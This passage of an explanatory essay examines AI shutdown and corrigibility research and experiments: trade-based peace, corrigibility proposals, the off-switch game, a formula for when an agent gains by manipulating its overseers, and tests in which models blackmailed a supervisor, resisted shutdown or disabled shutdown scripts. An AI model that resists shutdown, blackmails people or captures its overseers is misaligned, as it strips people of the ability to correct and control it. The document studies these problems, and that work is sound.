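Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A contract not to overthrow humanity would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it if an AI broke it. But an AI could sign millions of small contracts, such as one to provide a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then the best choice for each side if it expects the other to keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first.

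Research suggests that trade makes conflict less likely among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less violence between the two groups today. But these groups need similar things and can hurt each other, and neither is certain to be true of people and a very capable machine.

The model also depends on how patient both sides are. Salib and Goldstein ignore the discounting of later gains and write that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. That is true only for extremely patient players. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which never reaches 5,000. With their numbers, peace is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. This limit may not be a serious problem if exchanges happen every second, but it could be if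 they take weeks or if the AI expects someone to switch it off soon.

The payoff for attacking also stays at 5,000 however long the winner lives. That makes sense if 5,000 already includes all the winner's future gains. But if the winner can use what it captured to produce more every year, as in the energy example, the payoffs from attacking and trading both grow over time, and trading doesn't necessarily yield more in the long run.

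Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that legal rights could help an AI gather enough wealth to overpower people. They would grant those rights only on the condition that the AI doesn't use its resources to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight and to keep their activities private.

### Peace on bad terms

The strongest part of their argument is that fighting destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40%, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

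When the sides are less equal, the same calculation shows why peace might not protect people's quality of life. If the machine had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect to get 76% of the resources from a war, and people could expect 4%. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but people might get as little as 4% of the resources from it. They would avoid a war but still lose most of their income. Growth could make up for this loss if trade greatly increased the total resources, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

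They admit that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, but argue that an AI would need to be extraordinarily powerful before this became true. It would have to win quickly and with little loss, before people could damage it or destroy the resources it wanted, or else have so few limits on what it could do that human work was of no use to it. An AI short of energy might also get more by building fusion reactors.

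Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a machine that does have that much power. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he answers the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up about 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't give you $77.18 just because he can afford it, even though that is the same share of a $170 billion fortune.

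Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would persuade the machine to leave Earth's sunlight to people either. People would have to use that sunlight to produce something the machine valued more than what it could make with the same sunlight. He points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but the land was often worth more to them than trade with its owners.

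Salib and Goldstein disagree with Yudkowsky less than it seems. In the energy example, Salib and Goldstein expect the agent to lose more than 7 through conflict until it becomes very powerful, while Yudkowsky describes an agent that would lose almost nothing. If both views are right, trade could protect people for some time but become less reliable as machines improved. People could help keep the agent's losses from conflict high, for example by retaining control of the machines' power supply.

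Arnault may not give $77 to a stranger, but he might well give it to a cause he cared about slightly. Likewise, the machine would need to care only slightly about people's survival to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. But it would have to care about the right thing, since the agent in the Bit Universe that valued the human region still rearranged it.

### Income, safety and control

A machine that trades with people and never threatens them can still make their lives worse, for example by paying low wages or by creating dangers that it accepts because someone else will bear the harm.

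Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant for profit and can save $200,000 a year by inspecting its pipes less often. Fewer inspections would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak, which would cost the neighbours $50 million in injuries and illness and the company $5 million in fines. On average, the extra risk costs the company $50,000 a year and the neighbours $500,000. The agent reduces the inspections because the company saves four times as much as it expects to pay in extra fines. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, the agent would keep inspecting the pipes as often as before.

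Human managers make decisions like this too, which is partly why safety and liability laws exist. An agent might obey those laws more consistently than a manager would if breaking them reliably brought heavy penalties. It would also be better at finding harms the law doesn't cover.

People can lose control over their own affairs without any agent setting out to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI takes over more of the work.

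People also control these institutions directly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors expect this control to weaken too. For example, companies that earn more from AI could spend more on lobbying and win laws that let them replace more people, who would then have even less money and influence. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. A hospital might let an agent allocate its beds because the agent was faster, and ten years later have nobody left who knew how to do it.

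Unlike the danger posed by the chess robot, this one doesn't require an agent to resist shutdown or seek power, and people make most of the decisions. Purely instrumental agents could still speed it up. An agent told to cut a company's costs won't keep staff just because they know how to run things without it, unless its goal includes preserving that knowledge.

People can keep their influence after an institution stops needing their work. Retired people are the most obvious example, since most of them do no paid work but in many countries have pensions, health care and considerable political influence. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its voters. But retired people have working children, and most workers expect to retire, so workers also have reason to protect pensions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, while some other oil states have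 never had to listen to their citizens. These cases suggest that laws and institutions can protect people who are no longer needed, provided those laws and institutions are strong before the change begins.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies more optimistically that people will control the wealth AI creates and spend it on human purposes. Machines that faithfully followed their owners' wishes could help by warning owners who were giving up too much control. But that wealth might belong to only a few people. Someone who owned nothing would then depend on the owners' generosity, even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

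### A kind master

The most comfortable way to lose control would be to live under a machine that has complete power over people and uses it to look after them. In 1970, Minsky said that if computers ever took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much AI safety work aims to ensure that a machine with this much power would treat people well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under such a machine would still not be free.

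Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of *domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks that people living under a superintelligent machine would fail this test, because they would have good reason to keep it happy.

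He considers several ways to rescue the friendly machine:

- It might interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- It might ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. He replies that citizens can trust a government with power because they can ultimately overthrow it, whereas a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to do so.
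- Its designers might guarantee that it never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks people would remain at its mercy unless it was *unable* to act against them, and doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also fix any mistake it made about what people's interests were.

He concludes that if AI research could really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

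Even a machine whose only final goal was human welfare would have the same reasons as the chess robot to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off. It might take control of hospitals, farms and governments because it judged, perhaps correctly, that it would run them better.

One possible reply to Sparrow is that a purely rational machine has no whims. A river can flood a valley at any time, but nobody thinks it dominates the people who live there. If the machine's goal were fixed, people could learn what it would do and plan around it, as they do with the river. Unlike the river, though, the machine would react to what people said or planned if that affected its goal, so they would still have to be careful not to get in its way.

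A better reply is that freedom from domination is only one part of a good life. A factory worker whose boss can dismiss her for any reason is already dominated in Pettit's sense. If a machine gave her a secure income and cured her child's illness, she might reasonably think she was better off, even though she now depended on the machine instead of her boss. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but wants them to see that prospect as a threat and not a promise. People who agreed would have no way to change their minds later, whereas the worker can look for another job if a new boss turns out to be worse.

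## Whether a rational agent can be given goals that keep it harmless

People would still be at the mercy of a machine that ran everything for their benefit unless they could switch it off. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry argues that designers can prevent this by wording the machine's goals carefully. He proposes that a goal should apply only while the machine is running and should always be subject to further instructions. He would also add a clause that tells the machine never to resist shutdown or reprogramming and reduces its reward to zero if it does.

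### What conditions on a goal remove

Suppose an agent answers customers' questions and gets a point for each answer. It answers 100 questions a day, and its owners plan to switch it off after five days. It earns 500 points if it lets them and 1,000 if it delays them for another five days. The agent gains by stopping later, even though nothing that happens after it stops affects its score.

Designers could instead score the agent on its daily average, so that an agent answering 100 questions a day scores 100 whether it runs for five days or ten. But if it answered 120 questions on the first day and expected to answer only 80 a day after that, its best plan would be to get itself switched off that evening, before later days lowered its average.

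Deadlines are more reliable. An agent that has to finish by Friday gains nothing from running on Saturday, and by Wednesday it has only two days' work to protect. This weakens its incentive to keep itself running but doesn't remove it, and many of the jobs people want agents for take much longer than a week.

The penalty clause fails in the case that matters most, when the agent has an all-or-nothing task. Such an agent has earned nothing until it finishes, so if its owners are about to switch it off, it has no points to lose by resisting, whereas an agent that has already earned 500 points would lose them all. A score of minus 1,000 for resisting would fix this, but the designers would then have to define resistance. Locking the server room door clearly counts, but it is less clear whether leaving bad news out of a progress report does, or making the owners so dependent on the agent that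 they never want to switch it off.

Boudry adds in a footnote that a machine should be indifferent to shutdown by authorised people, so it also needs to know who is authorised. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how much this matters. They took records of agents working on programming and command-line tasks, inserted a request to stop, and noted what each of seven models did next. In the main experiment of 63,000 tests, the models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

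Without the signature, models had difficulty obeying the right people and ignoring the wrong ones. On the command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied when it could check the signature, but failed to comply in 23% of runs when it couldn't. The researchers also tested the models with requests to stop, hidden in files they read while working, which they should have ignored. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped in 26 of these 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one. Another model, Kimi K3, postponed shutdown even after confirming that a request was genuine, because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

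### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Years before Boudry's essay, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined how to specify an agent that doesn't mind being switched off. The paper calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have reason to resist by default. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, such an agent should want to keep its off switch working, but it shouldn't want to stop people from pressing the switch or to make them press it.

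These conditions are hard to meet together. If a delivery agent expects 100 points from a day's work and 10 points from being switched off, it has reason to guard the switch. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 150, it has reason to press the switch itself. To remove both incentives, they would have to keep the two values exactly equal, even as the value of carrying on changes throughout the day.

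*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes Armstrong's proposal to add a correcting term that keeps the agent's score the same whether or not it is switched off. In this example, the agent would get 90 extra points whenever someone switched it off, so it would score 100 either way and wouldn't give up anything to prevent or cause shutdown.

But it also wouldn't give up any points to maintain the switch. If a wire came loose and repairing it meant losing one point, the agent would leave the switch broken. If removing the switch made room for one more parcel, it would remove the switch, because 101 is more than 100.

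The agent would also plan as though nobody would ever press the switch, since pressing it never changes the score. Suppose it can take a fast mountain road with nowhere to pull over, worth 100 points, or a slower road with lay-bys, worth 95. Its owners might prefer the slower road in case they have to stop the van halfway. The agent takes the mountain road, because the correcting term gives it the full 100 points even if they stop it on a blind bend.

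Soares and his co-authors also wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any new systems the agent builds. They concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a proposal that met all their requirements.

Another approach is to make being shut down the agent's final goal, as Goldstein and Robinson propose in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). The agent does useful work as a means to that end. If it ever escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. Soares and his co-authors had already warned that such an agent would have reason to manipulate people into switching it off. For example, if a hospital always switched off agents that leaked patients' records, an agent could get itself switched off quickly by leaking records. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, but the leak would already have harmed patients by the time the agent was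 switched off.

### A reason to stop when someone asks

People want an agent that keeps working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefers to stop, rather than one that is indifferent to shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this with walking his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting, it prefers to eat it, but when Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to obey.

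Thorstad uses the dog to criticise a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its off button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, while an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about the interference once someone had asked it to stop.

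Whether training can produce such an agent is a separate question. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation with many alternatives to shutdown, the agent gets more reward by staying on under most of those functions. Thorstad finds this implausible. He compares it to expecting someone who has learned not to steal to be tempted by an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. He points out that today's systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

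He argues against the claim that people couldn't stop an agent from causing an existential catastrophe, and his argument assumes that the request to stop is urgent and well explained. Most requests that affect people's quality of life aren't like that. For example, an agent that would stop if scientists warned it that it was about to kill everyone might not stop when a tenant complained about the heating.

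### The off-switch game

A request to stop can also be useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If she can always tell whether the action is good for her, she allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one:

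EU(act) = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

EU(switch off) = 0

EU(defer) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers because it learns something from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare this to the principle that free information never makes a decision worse. If a random power cut, rather than her decision, stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, so the robot would act immediately.

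People also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

EU(defer) = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring then beats acting only if the error rate *e* is below 0.4. If *e* is 0.3, deferring is worth 3 and the robot still asks, but if *e* is 0.5, deferring is worth 1 and the robot acts without asking her.

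Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks it is probably good. By the same arithmetic, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge, and loses by asking anyone else.

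The main weakness of the off switch in the game is that a robot that keeps learning about people will usually become more certain of what they want, so it will have less reason to defer to them. Sometimes it should defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot's certainty may be mistaken. A robot that had wrongly concluded that elderly people prefer to be left alone would treat their complaints as errors, much as the car treats the toddler's.

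A robot that had learned what people want could still be uncertain about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew a person's wishes perfectly could still choose something disastrous because it lacked information she had. This gives even a well-informed robot a reason to listen to her, as long as it accepts that she might know something it doesn't.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. If its goal were to calculate digits of pi, her decision to switch it off would give it no information about how to calculate more digits.

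### An agent that is sure it knows best

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers agents that have stopped learning from people's objections. Clark calls a goal "settled" if the agent sees no benefit in people overriding it. Such an agent doesn't think people might know more about the goal or catch its mistakes. The possibility that they will intervene then has only disadvantages for the agent, even if its goal is human welfare and its designers specified that goal correctly.

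Clark compares four things the agent could do about this cost. It could comply and accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove them. For anything other than complying, the agent's net gain is

R = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is what the agent recovers if it does, and *c* is what the agent gives up to make the attempt. The attempt provokes an intervention with probability *p*, in which case the agent loses *d*′ instead of *d*, the loss it already expected from possible interventions.

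Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being overridden and would lose 50 points if this happened, so *d* is 5. A campaign to win over its overseers uses 0.5 points and has a 60% chance of recovering 4 points. If people discover the campaign and respond, the agent loses 60 points. With a 2% risk of discovery, the agent gains 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.02 × 55 = 0.8 points on average, so it runs the campaign. With a 5% risk, it would lose 0.85 points on average, so it complies.

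A machine that values human welfare has no reason to get rid of humanity, because that would leave no human welfare. It can still have reason to mislead its overseers, since this may hurt hardly anyone. If 1,000 people oversee a machine that serves eight billion and weighs everyone's welfare equally, the overseers' welfare counts for one eight-millionth of the total. If the machine measures welfare only by how people feel, deceiving the overseers without upsetting them does not reduce welfare by that measure.

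Clark distinguishes this "capture" from trust, although people intervene less often in both cases. People trust the machine when they can see clearly what it is doing and choose not to interfere. Under capture, the machine has distorted what they see, so they no longer know when to use the off switch, even if it still works.

Designers could prevent capture by making the machine count the loss of accountable government as a harm to everyone, not just to the overseers. They could also forbid it from manipulating overseers, however large the benefit. Or they could build a machine that expects its overseers to catch its errors, which would restore its reason to defer to them in the off-switch game.

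Clark says the argument establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what a machine will do. A well-behaved machine whose overseers almost never intervene has little to gain from influencing them. Clark also accepts that people dispute how common settled goals are. The formula is most useful as a guide to what people can change. In the example, a slightly better chance of discovery was enough to stop the campaign.

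### No preference about when to stop

Clark assumes that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley's own solution to the shutdown problem is to build an agent for which this isn't always true.

Suppose an agent analysing some data can stop after 50,000 steps with a result scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with a result scoring 9 or 7. Thornley wants an agent that prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but has no preference between any early result and any late one. It would choose at random between the best early result and the best late one. He calls this *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

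Having no preference between two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent were indifferent between the early 5 and the late 9, raising the 5 to a 6 would make it choose the early result every time. Thornley's agent would still choose at random, so its designers don't need the exact balancing of values that Armstrong's correcting term required.

Together with some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls *Neutrality*. Roughly, the agent never accepts a worse result at each possible shutdown time in order to change when shutdown is likely to happen. Cullen and colleagues give an example in which an agent is writing a summary of a legal case:

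| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend effort delaying it | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will delay shutdown, but a neutral agent won't, because delaying makes its summary worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

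Neutrality protects people only when the agent would have to give something up to resist or delay shutdown. It also lets the agent do anything that improves its results at every shutdown time, even if this makes it harder to switch off. Taking over more computers could be an example. When a reader asked whether a neutral agent might create other agents that weren't neutral, one of the paper's authors agreed that POST alone doesn't prevent this, but replied that exact copies would also be neutral and that people would probably notice, because the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

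Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose people want the best possible data analysis, and the result would score 5 with an earlier shutdown and 9 with a later one. An agent that always chooses the later shutdown scores 9, while one that chooses at random averages 7. The loss grows without limit as the later result improves. This loss matters when the agent controls its own running time, but it matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, as a working off switch is supposed to ensure.

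### The money pump

There is an older objection to agents with gaps in their preferences, which is that someone can exploit them. Suppose Thornley's agent expects an early shutdown with a score of 6, and a trader offers it a series of swaps:

1. It swaps the early 6 for a late 9. It has no preference between them, so nothing stops it from accepting.
2. It swaps the late 9 for an early 5. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

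The agent again faces an early shutdown, but with 5 points instead of 6, which it likes less. The trader can repeat the swaps to bring it down to 4, then 3, and eventually to nothing. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. If the agent accepts each offer with a probability of one half, it completes the first cycle one time in four. Thornley's agent lacks preferences between some options, but its preferences are not circular like those of Omohundro's traveller.

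Many people conclude that a capable machine would fill in the missing preferences and end up maximising expected utility. If they are right, Thornley's agent would become less safe as it became more capable.

Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by remembering the options it has turned down and never choosing one that is worse than any of them. By making the first swap, it turns down the early 6, so it will refuse the early 5. It keeps the late 9 and the trader gets nothing. The agent still has no general preference for stopping early or late.

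However, the rule affects the agent's later behaviour. After the first swap, the agent will always refuse the early 5, so in that situation it acts as if it preferred the later shutdown. A critic could worry that an agent with a long history of such choices would behave more and more as though it had a complete ranking. The extent of this effect depends on which offers the agent has turned down, because it could still choose either way if offered an early 7.

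The money pump argument gives a capable agent a reason to avoid sequences of choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The agent can do this by ranking every outcome or by remembering what it has turned down, so the argument doesn't show that every capable machine must maximise expected utility. Developers might still unintentionally produce machines that do, because ordinary training rewards whichever shutdown time brings the higher score.

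### Training agents to be neutral

Developers can reward randomness directly. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method that puts an agent in the same situation many times. The more often the agent has chosen a particular running time, the less reward it gets for choosing it again. It therefore earns the most reward by varying its running time and doing as well as possible within each one.

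Cullen and colleagues used this method on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same running time and 1 means choosing evenly between two. Agents with ordinary training scored 0 in new grids, while agents trained with the new method scored about 0.75. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had, 74% compared with 64% to 67%. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that randomness kept the agents from relying too heavily on their training grids. But this measure doesn't count the coins an agent misses by stopping early, so it doesn't address Thorstad's complaint.

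The researchers also trained four small language models on written choices like the data-analysis example. They tested them on choices like the legal summary, where delaying shutdown raised the expected score but made the result worse at each shutdown time. In October 2026, they replaced an earlier version of these results after finding that the order of the options had influenced some answers. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models chose to delay shutdown.

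| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutral training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

It is encouraging that the training carried over at all, because the models had never trained on choices involving probabilities. The training also hadn't simply made them answer at random, since they still usually delayed shutdown when this improved the result and usually declined when delaying also lowered the expected score. But in the main test, all four still gave something up to delay shutdown about two thirds of the time or more, which few people would find reassuring.

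These models were also answering questions about shutdown and had no way to prevent it. An agent in the middle of a real task might behave differently, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use computers and browse the web. They hope neutrality will be easier to teach than good values, because it is a simple pattern and developers can easily see how long an agent chose to run. If so, neutrality could serve as a backup when training gives an agent the wrong goal, but they haven't yet tested this.

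### Systems that predict but do not act

All these proposals give a machine a goal and then try to limit what it will do to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues would rather build machines that have no goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that produces theories to explain the data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give probabilities instead of choosing actions, and would report its uncertainty.

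Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI for scientific research, for safety work on more powerful systems, and as a check on agents. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a group of clinics is about to cancel a contract. The Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that the cancellation will cause a clinic to run out of insulin. If the clinics have set a limit of 0.1%, the system blocks the cancellation. The agent's only goal can still be to save money. However, the check covers only harms that someone has thought to ask about, and it works only if the agent can't get around it.

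A system without goals could still influence events, because its predictions can change what people do. If it forecast that a candidate would lose an election, some of her supporters might stay at home. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. The system would then gain nothing by choosing a self-fulfilling forecast. However, the forecast may be less accurate in the real world, where people read it.

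They also expect the Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power would bring the AI closer to it. An agent's training, however, may fit several goals, including some that nobody intended. This is a good reason to prefer predictors, but it comes from a research plan and has not been demonstrated in a finished system.

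People might turn even a perfect predictor into an agent. Armstrong did this with his question-answering Oracle by connecting it to a simpler program that acted on its answers, and anyone with access to a Scientist AI could try the same. Bengio and colleagues accept that some people may build dangerous agents deliberately. Many others would be tempted to build ordinary agents, because a predictor can forecast what a shop will sell next month but leaves the shopkeeper to order the stock.

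## How AI agents have behaved in tests and incidents

Some shopkeepers already have agents that can order stock. Most of these are *language-model agents*, which are language models connected to tools so they can carry out multi-step tasks. They have no bodies and work towards goals that people set, so they are the closest thing yet to the machine in the original question. But nobody has written a utility function into them, and a model that learned from human writing may not pursue anything as steadily as the chess robot pursues wins.

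### How consistently language models pursue a goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models go wrong in a consistent way. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The total error is the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose a bakery needs 100 loaves a day. An agent that always orders 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its error is 100. An agent that orders 90 on half the days and 110 on the others has no bias and a variance of 100, so its error is also 100. Only the first agent behaves as if its goal were to order too much bread. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

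A machine that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would score close to 0. Hägele and colleagues gave several models from 2025 the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

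Larger models made fewer errors. Within one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error). The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it over many steps.

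Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested were not purely rational agents. They are weaker evidence that such models are safe, because the method measures only errors on tasks with a known right answer. A chess robot that won every game and also stopped people from unplugging it would have no error. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

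In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently nearly every time. A single alarming reply from a model is therefore weak evidence of what it would usually do.

### The blackmail test

The best-known alarming reply came from an email agent in a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Thorstad recounts that the researchers gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

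Boudry attributes this apparent self-preservation to role-play, and argues in his Human Progress essay that the set-up practically invited blackmail. The emails presented the shutdown as the permanent erasure of everything the system had recorded. Sympathetic colleagues wrote about losing "our Alex in just a few hours", as if a friend were about to be executed.

Other versions of the experiment make the role-play explanation harder to assess. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced only replacement, and still did so when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings. A defender of the explanation can say that an employee facing replacement is also a familiar character, and that fictional villains ignore warnings. But an explanation that fits every result predicts very little, so a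 scenario without drama is a better test.

An AI agent that is only imitating harmful behavior can still cause harm, as Boudry accepts. The dramatic cues can also arise without a researcher planting them, since people at ordinary companies have affairs and send emotional emails about colleagues who are leaving.

How to prevent blackmail depends on why a model does it. If the model blackmails people because the situation resembles a thriller, developers could train it on different stories. That may not help if the model does it to keep running long enough to finish its work and blackmail is still an effective way to do so.

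### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Palisade Research used a much more mundane scenario. In the version Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

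Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over any other.

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In the expected-utility calculation for shutdown, this is the case where shutdown is certain and complying is worth nothing. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would resist, even if it didn't mind being off.

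In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers tested this reading on their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running a similar maths task 1,000 times in each of five versions. The table shows how often the model complied immediately.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
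| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No statement about priority, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how defiant the model was, because the researchers counted any action except running the command immediately as a failure to comply, including attempts to save the model's answers or submit them early. Some failures were more serious, such as attempts to disable the shutdown program. In the second version, the model's written reasoning mentioned completing the task or not losing its work in every failure, and in 89% of them it also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

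The last two rows are the most informative, because an agent that valued its own existence would have had the most to lose when a newer model was about to replace it, and would still have wanted to exist after finishing its maths. Gemini complied every time in both versions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive.

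A reader of their post disagreed with one of the researchers about what this means for instrumental convergence. The reader pointed out that the theory predicts models will resist shutdown to finish a task, and argued that these models followed that reasoning but gave more weight to explicit instructions. The researcher distinguished a *narrow* version, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from a *general* tendency to preserve itself that training might have produced. The researcher thought the narrow version was enough to explain the results, but did not claim to have ruled out the general one. The reader saw no real difference, since a model that reasoned further would conclude that staying on helps with many more tasks.

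The experiment can't settle this, but it helps distinguish three explanations that people often confuse. The table shows what we would expect under each if a model had an opportunity to resist.

| Situation | Values survival for its own sake | Wants only to finish the task | Imitates a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Depends on the story |
| Another system is certain to finish the task | Resists | Complies | Depends on the story |
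| The scenario is dull, but resisting would help the task | Resists | Resists | Usually complies |

Google DeepMind's last version corresponds to the first row and is evidence against a survival drive. Nobody has tested the second row in this experiment. The version with a newer model comes close, but it also included the statement that shutdown took priority, so the model might have complied for that reason alone.

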